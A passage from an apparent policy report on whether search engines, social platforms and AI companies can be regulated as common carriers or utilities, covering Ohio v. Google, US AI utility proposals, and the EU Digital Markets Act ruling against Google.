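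Hinkle thought the use of algorithms could matter later, when a court asks whether the state's reasons are good enough. He thought a platform that mainly shows people whatever will keep them engaged might have to accept regulation that a newspaper would not. He cited litigation over a different Florida law, which bans social media accounts for children under 14, as an example. In October 2026, an appeals court allowed the state to enforce this ban because it thought the law probably did not depend on the content of speech, according to the Associated Press story *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law that targets social* (Free Speech Center, 2026).

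Hinkle also found two provisions of SB 7072 probably too vague to enforce. One forbids platforms to place posts by or about candidates "ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position than" other posts. "Equal treatment" in ranking is impossible if it means equal positions, because every post in a feed is above or below some other post. A platform could therefore comply only by shutting down. Florida replied that the provision means chronological order, but the text does not say so.

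The other is Florida's consistency rule, which resembles the first half of Germany's discrimination ban. But the German rule covers only systematic departures from a company's own criteria, and a regulator enforces it. Under Florida's rule, a jury could penalise a company heavily for judging one post differently from another. Hinkle noticed that Florida's two positions also conflicted, since it is hard to call a decision inconsistent if a preprogrammed algorithm made it entirely on its own.

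Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* reported that a trial was due to start on 8 September 2026. In early September, NetChoice still listed the June order as the latest event in the case. Both sides have followed the Eleventh Circuit's narrowed version of the injunction, so Florida can't enforce the rules on candidates and ranking.

### Ohio sues Google

Ohio tried to reach a similar result without a new law. On 8 June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a court in Delaware County to declare that Google Search was already a common carrier or a public utility under Ohio common law, the rules judges have developed through their decisions. He did not ask for damages. He complained that Google favoured its own products in its results, and cited a study in which about 65% of searches ended without a click to another company's site. MediaPost's *Ohio Appeals Court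 Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results* reports Google's answer that many people only want a fact, such as a weather forecast or an exchange rate. J.D. Vance, not yet elected to public office, urged the court to rule against Google.

In May 2022 Judge James Schuck ruled that Google was not a public utility but let Ohio's claim that it was a common carrier continue, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Ohio, Google Trade Blows in Google Search Common Carrier Clash* (2024). He wanted evidence on whether search affected the public enough to make Google a carrier. Goldman (2022), in *Is Google's Search Engine a "Common Carrier"?*, asked whether Google was supposed to be carrying for the people who search, the websites it lists, or both. Ohio never found a good answer. Shippers pay a railway to move their goods, but websites do not hire Google to deliver their pages. People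 who search already get the same service as everyone else, which is all that a carrier traditionally owes its customers.

Schuck ended the case on 15 August 2025. *Google Search Isn't a "Common Carrier" (DUH)* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his reasoning that if anyone carries information between Google and a user, it is the user's internet provider, a point Ohio conceded. Yost appealed two weeks later.

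At the hearing in April 2026, Presiding Judge Andrew King asked whether a ruling for Ohio would also open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation (Bloomberg Law, *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback*, 2026). On 8 June 2026, five years after Yost sued, King and two colleagues ruled unanimously for Google. King had once worked in Yost's office, so political hostility is unlikely to explain the ruling.

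### A results page is not cargo

Ohio's definition of a common carrier has two parts. The business must transport people or other people's property for payment, and it must offer to serve the whole public without distinction. King explained the first part by comparing a carrier to someone who looks after another person's goods and returns them unchanged. *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules*, published by The Volokh Conspiracy, includes long extracts showing how he applied it. A query reaches Google in the user's own words, and King was willing to assume that Google might have to accept it fairly. But Ohio was complaining about the results page. King called producing that page "curation and synthesis, not carriage", since Google assembles it from its own index, using its own judgments of relevance, and it does not exist until the user asks for it.

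This is convincing for a results page but would be less so for some other services. Email arrives as the sender wrote it, and King remarked that Gmail looks more like a carrier than search does, although a federal appeals court had doubted that even Gmail was one. A social network falls between search and email, since it delivers posts unaltered but chooses their order.

### No price to review

King next argues that carrier law, which traditionally dealt with prices, has no price to regulate when a service is free. Google charges its users nothing and earns its money from advertisers, so any duty not to discriminate would have to apply to the content and order of its search results.

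This account oversimplifies the history. Innkeepers had to take in travellers long before anyone regulated their rates, and AT&T had to connect other companies' lines as well as charge fairly. Google also has paying customers, and a regulator could use something like the telephone rules to examine what it charges advertisers, but that wouldn't help websites that rank badly in the unpaid results.

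The objection is much stronger as a point about remedies. A judge can order a railway to refund an overcharged shipper without knowing anything about the goods, but to correct a search engine that ranks a shopping site fifth, the judge has to decide where the site belongs. Ohio was asking for a declaration, so it could leave the question of remedies for later, but King thought any remedy would take the court far outside its usual role.

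### Ranking as speech

King also considered the free speech objection, citing *Moody* and *Tornillo*. A carrier duty on search would make Google carry, rank or display material it would rather leave out or place lower. He concluded that carrier status would "trigger" First Amendment scrutiny, which Ohio had hoped to avoid. He did not need this argument to decide the case, but offered it as a further reason not to broaden the old definition.

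The Cato Institute's *Ohio v. Google* describes a brief in which the libertarian think tank supported Google and traced Ohio's theory to progressive writers of the 1960s and 1970s who wanted a public right of access to newspapers. Conservative states now make that argument. Cato's comparison with a newspaper's choice of opinion articles works well for political material but fits the original complaint rather badly, since Yost's office was mainly worried about Google sending people to its own products.

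American law restricts anticompetitive conduct, even by newspapers. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust order against the *Lorain Journal*, an Ohio newspaper that had refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. The newspaper had to accept the advertisements because it had rejected them to destroy a competitor, not because it objected to their content. A rule against companies favouring their own products has a better chance in court if it targets anticompetitive conduct, as that order did, and does not mention balance or viewpoints.

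A rule that protects search results as speech stops Ohio from adjusting Google's results, but it also protects a company that suppresses political material to please a foreign government. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal case that King cited, the judge held that Baidu, a Chinese search engine, had a First Amendment right to keep articles about democracy in China out of results shown to Americans.

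### A matter for the legislature

Ohio relied on *Munn*, arguing that search was so important and so dominated by one company that it had become "affected with a public interest". King accepted that Google has enormous influence but concluded that *Munn* does not let judges turn a new kind of business into a carrier. In that case, the Illinois legislature had regulated the grain elevators, and the Supreme Court had only decided that the constitution allowed it. Ohio's legislature had passed no such law for search engines.

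The Open Markets Institute's *Amicus Brief Urges Ohio Court of Appeals to Uphold State’s Authority* (2025) took the opposing view. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, described more than three centuries in which courts as well as legislatures had imposed duties on businesses that offered to serve the public. The institute is right about the history, as King's own account begins with a case about a ferryman in 1348, when no statute regulated ferries. But the ferryman was carrying someone else's property, so the history does not refute King's first argument.

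King also suggested that federal communications policy might override a state carrier rule for search, because federal law treats search engines as information services. This argument is probably the weakest part of the ruling, since the FCC's lack of authority over information services has let states keep their own net neutrality rules.

Leaving the question to legislatures helps them only so much, because, as Goldman points out in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, the court also warned them that any attempt to legislate will immediately raise First Amendment problems. Florida and Texas had already run into these problems. King did say that concerns about Google's power might justify narrowly drafted laws to promote transparency or address demonstrable harms.

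Ohio had 45 days to ask the state's supreme court to hear a further appeal. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026) lists no such appeal between the ruling and 20 November, although these announcements do not cover every filing. Yost has left office to join a conservative legal group, and Goldman doubts that the attorney general's office will want to continue without him.

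### Hosting and recommending

The law professor Eugene Volokh published a more moderate version of the carrier argument in 2021, before most of these rulings. He distinguished hosting posts, which lets anyone who looks for an author's page read them, from recommending posts to people who did not ask for them. Volokh thought a legislature could probably require the largest platforms to host lawful posts whatever their viewpoint, much as California had required the shopping centre to admit people collecting signatures. He thought the First Amendment protects recommendations. Volokh has disclosed that he co-wrote a 2012 paper, commissioned by Google, which argued that search results are protected speech, though his support for hosting duties runs against what a large platform would want.

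The law professors Ashutosh Bhagwat and Christopher Yoo reject the carrier comparison more completely. Bhagwat argues that platforms exercise editorial judgment and that removing unwanted material is part of what they offer, whereas a telephone company has no interest in what callers say. Yoo found that courts had identified carriers largely by whether a company offered to serve everyone or kept the right to choose, and that the company's First Amendment protection depended on the same thing. If Yoo is right, a legislature cannot use carrier status to take away editorial rights, because a company that exercises editorial judgment is not a carrier.

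Under Yoo's test, a company can escape carrier duties by reserving a right to refuse customers in its terms of service. Supporters of carriage find this perverse because it would exempt the companies with the most power to exclude people. Volokh's distinction avoids that problem, but it protects less than users might hope. In the earlier example of the school closure, a hosting duty would keep the notice online at its own address, but the platform could still keep it out of everyone's feed.

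### Which duties could survive

Carrier rules are most likely to survive in court when they cover private messages and email. The sender chooses the recipient, the message arrives unaltered, and the Court in *Moody* deliberately left such services out of its discussion of feeds. But a strict duty to deliver everything would rule out spam filters, which have to judge content, and would make email nearly unusable.

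A duty to host public posts is much less certain. Volokh's argument is respectable and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it, but the Eleventh Circuit found the ban on removing candidates' accounts likely unconstitutional. The rule letting banned users retrieve their own data is safer, because it doesn't require the platform to show anything to anyone else, and NetChoice's current complaint doesn't challenge it.

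General disclosure duties, such as publishing standards and announcing changes to them, have also fared well in court so far, but a duty to explain each moderation decision has not, because of the burden on services that remove millions of posts. Rules on how a company must rank political or journalistic content have the worst prospects. A legislature could perhaps draft a ranking rule aimed only at competition, but neither Florida nor Texas tried.

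### What this means for AI answers

King's reasoning about search applies even more strongly to AI assistants. If "curation and synthesis" takes Google Search outside the definition of a carrier, ChatGPT is further outside it, because it writes new sentences, while a results page contains links and short extracts in other people's words. Goldman remarked that the ruling already felt dated because Google now puts AI Overviews above its links, and he half-jokingly predicted a second round of lawsuits about them.

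The Constitution less clearly protects AI answers than search results. Kagan relied on standards that people had written and companies had applied, and AI developers have such standards too. But nobody at the company chooses individual answers, which was Barrett's concern. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

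A company that avoids a carrier's duties by treating an answer as its own product may also lose a carrier's immunity, because it can no longer easily say that someone else wrote the false or harmful part. The German regulators and the Munich court held Google responsible for AI Overviews on this reasoning.

The objection about free services is weaker for AI than for search, because many people pay a monthly subscription for an assistant and businesses pay AI developers according to how much text their software sends and receives. A regulator could compare the prices these customers pay. A law requiring developers to serve all paying businesses on the same terms would resemble AT&T's old duties more closely than anything Ohio asked of Google, and a court could enforce it without deciding what any answer should contain.

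## Proposals to regulate AI companies as utilities

Narechania and Sitaraman would apply several duties to AI, including a duty to serve all paying businesses on the same terms. They divide AI into four layers, each dependent on the ones below, and ask where competition is weak and which tool of utility regulation would help there. Since 2025, American politicians and activists have also called for AI to become a public utility, though most of their plans rely on public ownership or federal licences.

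### A different tool for each layer

When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application passes the request to a model, which runs on specialised chips in a cloud company's servers. Developers can download some models and run them themselves, but they can reach others only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's.

| Layer | Main tools that Narechania and Sitaraman propose |
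|---|---|
| Chips | Subsidies that help new manufacturers; equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
| Cloud | Separation from the model and application businesses; equal access at published prices; easier switching; a public cloud |
| Models | Equal access for outside developers; a common API; shared training |
| Applications | More competition in the layers below, alongside separate rules on bias and privacy |

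Narechania and Sitaraman would start by separating cloud computing from AI products. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to AI developers and also sell AI products that compete with those developers. If the law made them choose one business or the other, a regulator would only have to check what each company owned. But a company that designs its chips, servers and models together may get better performance from them. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that chips and cloud might belong together, and that outsiders struggle to tell whether a technical reason for integration is real or just an excuse.

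Where separating a company's two businesses would go too far, they would let it keep both but require it to treat rivals as it treats itself. They cite a 2023 report that Nvidia, when its chips were scarce, preferred not to allocate many to companies trying to compete with it. Regulators could also set prices directly.

A common API would let a developer move an application from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting it. Google and Anthropic both already accept requests in OpenAI's format, so this is partly possible without regulation. A more ambitious idea is federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its own data. If the law required it, competitors would have to share their improvements and might make fewer of them.

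Sitaraman returned to the subject in October 2026. He stressed that utility law never took a single form and that some of its rules were meant to speed up an industry's growth. He thinks lawmakers have to decide which layers of AI need regulation and which tools suit each one.

### Public options

Rahman also proposed public options, which are government-provided alternatives to private services. They put some pressure on private companies to improve, because dissatisfied customers can switch. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a public cloud for researchers and small developers, and give a Japanese government supercomputer as an example. They also warn that the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers computing power, could end up buying it from the same three cloud companies.

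Several governments have gone further and set up public AI programmes. A 2025 study by Sitaraman and Karun Parek, listed in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, examined such programmes in nine countries. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus. Anyone can inspect its weights and training data, and few private developers disclose that much.

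Cost is the main obstacle to a public cloud that could match the private ones. A single data centre complex near Saline, Michigan, will cost $56 billion, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. The CHIPS Act of 2022 committed less than that, $52.7 billion, to the entire American semiconductor industry. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves expect a public cloud to increase competition only marginally. A later Accelerator paper suggests waiting for an AI crash and then turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud, which would be cheaper.

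### Proving that a provider favours its own search service

Suppose a company sells access to its AI model and also runs an AI search service on that model. A rival search service can't afford to train an equally good model, so it buys access to the company's. How would a regulator find out whether the company was favouring its own service?

In January 2026, Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan proposed a nondiscrimination rule for AI providers. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*, a provider that offers an API to outsiders could not engage in "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated users. The rule would cover access, latency (the delay before a response), cost and quality of service. Showing discrimination would require different evidence for each.

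| Possible favouritism | What a regulator would have to inspect |
|---|---|
| The company's own service gets a new model weeks early | Release records, internal test schedules and contracts |
| Its requests go first when servers are busy | Server logs and the rules that set priority |
| It pays less for the model | Separate accounts for the search business |
| The rival gets a weaker version under the same name | Records of which version answered each request, and the same test questions sent by both routes |

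If a rival search service calls an AI company's model five times in a row to write one answer, and each call takes 0.3 seconds longer than it does for the company's own search service, the rival's answer arrives 1.5 seconds later. The rival can measure its own delay, but only someone with access to the company's logs can compare it with the delay for the company's service. Delays also vary with the length of a request and the time of day, so the regulator would have to compare similar requests sent at the same moment.

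Equal prices can still hide an advantage. Say the company charges everyone $2 per thousand answers, including its own search division. Each service earns $3 from advertising and spends $1.50 on everything except the model:

$$3.00 - 1.50 - 2.00 = -0.50$$

The rival loses 50 cents per thousand answers. The company's search division records the same loss, but its $2 payment stays inside the company. If running the model costs 80 cents, the company as a whole makes 70 cents. Economists call this a margin squeeze. American antitrust law does little to prevent it, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals need not leave them a profitable margin. A regulator would need accounts detailed enough to reveal the squeeze and a rule prohibiting it.

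Britain made such favouritism easier to detect. In 2005 the telephone company BT agreed to supply competitors with certain wholesale products on the same terms, and through the same systems, as its own retail business. A regulator could likewise require an AI company to run its search service through the API it sells to everyone else. The regulator would then look mainly for hidden access to the model outside that API, but the company would lose some of the efficiency of building its model and search service together.

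The phrase "similarly situated" would be harder to apply. In June 2025 Anthropic, which had its own coding product, cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, had to its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. A regulator would have had to decide whether a customer that might soon belong to a competitor was in the same situation as other customers, and whether capacity was really short.

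A provider could also avoid the proposed rule by closing its API to everyone, since the rule covers only companies that offer one. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Microsoft threatened in 2023 to cut off rival search companies that used data licensed from it for their own AI tools. In August 2025 Microsoft closed its general search APIs and directed customers to a service tied to its own cloud. Requiring equal treatment does little for rivals if every customer loses access, so the law would also need some duty to keep supplying existing customers.

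### Calls for utility regulation

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses the word "utility" differently, to describe how AI would be sold. In March 2026 he described a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water" and people buy it from OpenAI on a meter. A company can charge this way without being regulated as a utility. Petrol stations, for example, meter their sales but have no duty to open their books to a regulator.

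*Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a July 2025 essay in *Jacobin*, used "utility" in its legal sense. It called for utility regulation, arguing that AI models resemble electric infrastructure, and for a public jobs programme for workers displaced by AI. Its immediate concerns were job losses and dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices create biological weapons.

Abdul El-Sayed, running in Michigan's 2026 Democratic primary for the U.S. Senate, also called for AI companies to be publicly owned and regulated as utilities. His plan, Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm*, cites utility commissions' power to veto major company decisions as a precedent. It would let the public choose a bare majority of directors at leading AI companies, make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta sell any controlling interests in those companies, and create a safety agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.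 The plan does not include price controls or a duty to serve all customers alike. Congress has not enacted it.

### Public shareholding

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, which they would pay in stock. He released the text of his bill on 18 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported. The tax would apply to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*.

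*US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports estimates that the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. That assumes the companies are together worth $14 trillion and keep that value after the government takes half. Investors might well pay less for shares in a company whose profitable decisions the government could block.

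The power to block decisions may matter more than the money. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Todd Tucker, who thinks the bigger reason to consider the idea is "greater democratic control over our era's most disruptive technology". Sanders would give the government as many board seats as the other shareholders, so it could block decisions but not impose them. With El-Sayed's majority, the government could also impose decisions.

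Ownership also gives the government a reason to protect AI companies' profits. If the Treasury pays everyone a dividend from these companies, the government may hesitate to ban something that makes the companies money. El-Sayed told Bridge Michigan that public ownership would not help if nobody enforced safety requirements and something catastrophic happened, so he wanted regulation as well. President Trump called the general idea of a public stake "very interesting", but Congress has not passed Sanders's bill.

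### Federal charters

A framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released on 1 October 2026 would require every AI company to get a federal charter, as national banks do. Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would last ten years, and inspectors could order a company to shut down a system.

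The framework includes strict separation rules. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and an AI company could not run a search engine or a social network. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) says she wants to keep AI from being "baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses". In The Capitol Forum's opinion piece *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she added that separation would let more responsible alternatives emerge.

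Having Congress approve each large company would revive an old practice. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures chartered many canals, banks and turnpikes one by one. States later let anyone form a corporation by meeting general requirements, partly because individual charters had encouraged favouritism and bribery. Jayapal's rule would bring back some risk of both, since each large company would need Congress's approval every ten years. The framework also doesn't define "AI company". As of 28 November, she had not introduced it as a bill.

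The White House has taken a lighter approach through an accord between President Trump and AI developers. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it brought broadband under Title II in 2015, criticises the accord for leaving the companies to decide how much oversight they face.

### Regulation by treaty

Joanna Bryson, who studies technology ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, answers "Why, yes!" to the question in her title, *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* She thinks national regulators are too small for companies that operate everywhere, so she proposes treaties among willing governments. Companies would pay each country in proportion to the data, customers and infrastructure they used there, and would get stable laws and costs in return. No single country could veto a decision, but she suggests requiring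 the support of governments that represent about 70% of the population covered.

Participating governments could penalise or boycott companies that broke the rules. This would give small countries more leverage, but a company could still play governments against each other if they were free to leave the plan at any time. Bryson calls the plan ambitious. In May 2026, after discussing it with governments and companies for several years, she was still asking readers for legal and diplomatic advice.

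### Is the market already competitive enough?

Utility regulation is harder to justify when customers can switch and prices are falling. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the lowest price for a model matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Prices have kept falling since.

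These figures are a strong argument against regulating model prices. A telephone company must normally give 120 days' notice before changing a charge. If the cost of a service falls tenfold in a year, it falls by more than half in 120 days, so a price based on the cost at the time of notice would be about double the cost when it took effect.

The case against equal-access rules is weaker. By Menlo's figures, the three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88% even as their ranking changed. Falling model prices did not keep Windsurf from losing access to Claude. The companies are also not fully independent, since Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft owned one in OpenAI.

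The cloud market is more concentrated at the top and changes more slowly. Ramzanali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly two-thirds. He compares the cloud to the railways that once controlled 90% of coal transport. States and Congress eventually regulated the railways' prices. The three cloud companies have a much smaller share and compete with each other, but they also compete with their own customers.

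Models that anyone can download complicate the argument. Narechania and Sitaraman thought such models might quickly fall behind those of large, integrated companies. In January 2025, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a downloadable model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. A search company that loses access to one provider's model can therefore often run a downloadable one instead. It will probably still rent computing power from a large cloud company, which supports Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal to regulate the cloud most heavily.

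### Would regulators be too slow?

State Senator Mallory McMorrow, one of El-Sayed's opponents, favoured independent safety reviews of AI models over utility regulation. Her spokesperson, Jackson Boaz, told Bridge Michigan that utility regulation in Michigan was "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive". The FCC held informal talks over AT&T's interstate rates for three decades, which gives that complaint some support.

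Narechania and Sitaraman reply that AI products change quickly but the layers beneath them do not. OpenAI, for example, has added Oracle, Amazon and others to Microsoft, its original cloud supplier, but it still needs cloud computing. They also worry that waiting would give companies time to gain enough political power to block regulation. Their reply is a good defence of separation, which doesn't require a regulator to keep up with each new model, but it doesn't help much with complaints about unequal access. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice, so a ruling six months later would have been useless. A regulator would need the power to order a provider to maintain access during an investigation.

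### Would the rules protect today's leaders?

How much compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups depends heavily on which companies a law covers. Jayapal would require even small companies to have a charter, and her $1 billion threshold would cover some very young ones. Safe Superintelligence, for example, was valued at $5 billion within three months of its founding in June 2024, before it had a product. Sanders's revenue threshold would have exempted it.

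An equal-access rule is less likely to exclude newcomers, especially if it applies only to the largest providers. It might still strengthen those providers by making their models a safer choice for everyone who builds on them. A public cloud carries less of this risk because it gives new developers an alternative, provided the government doesn't rent it from the existing leaders.

### What the assistant tells people

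Few of these proposals deal with how an assistant selects information. An equal-access rule protects the businesses that pay to use a model. A model provider could treat two search services identically, and both could still ignore the same local newspaper. The newspaper might gain indirectly if the rule allowed more search services to survive, because one of them might choose its sources differently.

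El-Sayed's plan comes a little closer. It would ban deceptive AI-generated political media and require companies to meet standards for explaining why a model gave a particular answer, though researchers can't yet do this reliably. Public directors could also press a company to change how its assistant covers the news, including news about the government that appointed them. The plan would bar these directors from later jobs at large technology companies, but it includes no similar safeguard against political interference, which broadcasters such as the BBC have had to manage for a century.

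Jayapal's ban on combining AI with search would probably have the largest effect on the information people see. Google could no longer place its own AI summaries above its links, which would remove the conflict of interest that German regulators objected to. But ChatGPT also searches the web before answering many questions. If that counts as search, assistants would have to answer from their training alone, with no current sources to show the user.

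## The Digital Markets Act: a duty of fair ranking

The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services above similar ones from other companies. It is the closest law in force to a utility duty on ranking. Unlike Jayapal's proposal, which would separate AI from search, the Act lets one company run both. Before the Act, a business that thought Google had ranked it unfairly had to rely mainly on competition law.

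### From newspaper delivery to search results

American judges never fully accepted the essential facilities doctrine. The EU's Court of Justice accepted it on strict terms in *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, which had 3.6% of Austria's daily newspaper circulation. He wanted to pay to use the country's only nationwide home-delivery service, which belonged to a much larger publisher, Mediaprint. The court said he would have to show that a refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from his newspaper, that Mediaprint had no objective justification, and that he had no actual or potential substitute. Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks instead. He also couldn't rule out a second delivery network by showing that it would lose money at his circulation, because the test was whether one would be economically viable for a publisher as large as Mediaprint.

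Few websites could prove that Google is indispensable to them, because people can also reach them through advertisements, apps or a typed address. But the court has since narrowed the cases in which they have to prove it. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for putting its own shopping comparison service in a prominent box while its algorithms pushed competing services down the results. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, on the fourth page. Google argued that the Commission was in effect making it share a facility and should have applied the *Bronner* test. In *Google Shopping* (2024) the court disagreed, because Google already let competitors onto its results pages but treated them worse than its own service. The judges added that a dominant company does not always break the law by favouring its own products, so a regulator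 still has to prove the abuse in each case.

*Android Auto* (2025) went further, holding that *Bronner* does not protect the owner of a platform built for other companies to use as well. Google had refused to make an Italian app for finding and booking electric car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app can survive without the platform, although the owner may refuse on security grounds or because the connection is technically impossible. Search engines and feeds exist to show other people's material, so *Bronner* would now rarely protect the owner of a dominant one.

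Competition cases remain slow. The Commission opened *Google Shopping* in 2010, and the final judgment came fourteen years later. Competitors can then sue for damages, and Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) describes several doing so. But compensation is of limited use to a company that has already lost its customers.

### Who has to comply

The Digital Markets Act imposes its duties in advance, as utility law does. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three tests:

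- it had EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the service in at least three member states;
- the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- it reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller company after an investigation. Neither side has to define a market or prove dominance, which can take years in a competition case.

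Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper must not treat its own services and products "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar ones from third parties. It must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. The Act's definition of ranking covers services that present only one result.

### The decision on Google Search

Google has had to comply with the Digital Markets Act since 7 March 2024. It changed its results pages that month, and the Commission opened an investigation on 25 March. In its preliminary findings of 19 March 2025, the Commission said the changes were not enough. Google kept the changes as they were and told the Commission so in its 2025 and 2026 compliance reports.

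On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found Google in breach of the Digital Markets Act. The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games. PPC Land, a trade publication on search advertising, describes the 153-page decision in detail.

The Commission asks first whether Google offers something distinct from search, then whether similar services from others also appear in the results, and finally whether Google treats its own better. Someone who searches for a hotel may see an interactive map, filters for dates and guests, and up to four hotels, some with prices. The Commission considers this a separate service because people can compare offers there and start to book. Booking sites offer much the same service, but the results page has no comparable link to their own maps.

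A service can also be distinct because its content comes from somewhere other than a search of the web. Google fills its sports panel mostly with data licensed from selected companies, and its programmers wrote the solitaire game that appears when someone searches for it.

Google replied that the Act allows search results in any format, including direct answers, and that the Commission needed evidence of what users think each service is for. The Commission agreed about format, but judged each service's purpose by its functions. It also rejected Google's argument that a service is "similar" only if users treat it as a substitute.

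According to PPC Land, the Commission also held that it did not have to prove harm to competitors or users. This makes Article 6(5) much easier to enforce than competition law, but it also leaves less evidence of whether the rule does any good.

The fine was €460 million, about 0.13% of the 2025 worldwide revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and far below the 10% maximum. The order attached to it matters more, because Google had 60 days to comply, after which the Commission could impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue for each day of delay. Based on 2025 revenue of about €357 billion, those penalties could reach €49 million a day and exceed the fine within ten days.

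### Does compliance make search worse?

The order lets Google either give similar services the same prominence as its own or stop giving its own services prominence. An AI provider could likewise meet an equal-access rule by closing its API to everyone.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said that Google had to "strip away" live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants to comply with the Act. PPC Land (2026) contrasts this with an earlier reply from Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer. He argued that nothing in the Act requires Google to remove direct links to hotels or airlines, and that Google had chosen a design that set those businesses against comparison sites. Höppner is right about the text, but removal is a lawful way to comply, so the Commission can hardly deny all responsibility for it.

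The evidence on results comes mostly from interested parties. Google cites a survey of 5,000 European consumers in which 60% said they had to search for longer than before the Act, and 42% of frequent travellers found flight and hotel results less helpful. The first figure depends on people remembering how long a search took two years ago, which they are not very good at. Mirai, which supplies technology to hotels, reported more concrete figures in PPC Land. Hotels in markets covered by the Act lost 30% of their clicks and 36% of their direct bookings compared with hotels in markets outside it.

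Mirai's figures support Google's claim that hotels lost business after it redesigned its pages, but they do not show that a different design would have had the same effect. Some of the lost bookings probably went to intermediaries, the largest of which, Booking.com, is also a gatekeeper. Comparable figures for airlines are scarce. The best-known evidence on comparison sites is older. The Commission reported in 2017 that traffic to some of them had fallen suddenly by 85% in Britain and 92% in Germany after Google demoted them.

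The businesses that the rule protects also disagree about what they want. In CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), issued on the day of the decision, rail, airline and hospitality organisations welcomed the finding against Google but feared that its remedy would favour intermediaries over companies that sell directly. Intermediaries and direct sellers both want to appear at the top of the same screen, and the Act does not say how to divide that space between them.

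Google released redesigned search results across Europe in early September. *Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026) reports that competitors such as Expedia or Booking.com can now appear ahead of Google's own results. Google also added units for suppliers of hotels, flights, transport and products (Southern, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA*), which may answer part of the joint statement. A Google official called the changes the "largest reduction in quality" in the search engine's history (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality*). The Commission had described some of the changes that Google was testing in July as substantial progress, but it was still assessing those for shopping advertisements and sports.

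### Sharing search data

Article 6(11) covers a different advantage, Google's ability to learn from what people search for and which results they choose. It requires Google to share its ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising personal data.

The data matters most for rare searches. Suppose Google handles 90% of searches and a competitor handles 1%. If people enter a popular query 10,000 times a month, the competitor receives it about 100 times and can learn which result they prefer. If they enter a rare query 20 times a month, Google receives it about 18 times, and the competitor will usually not receive it at all.

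Google's original offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, according to PPC Land. Google had a reason to remove some of these queries, since a rare query may contain a person's name and illness. But removing nearly all of them took away the data that competitors could not collect for themselves.

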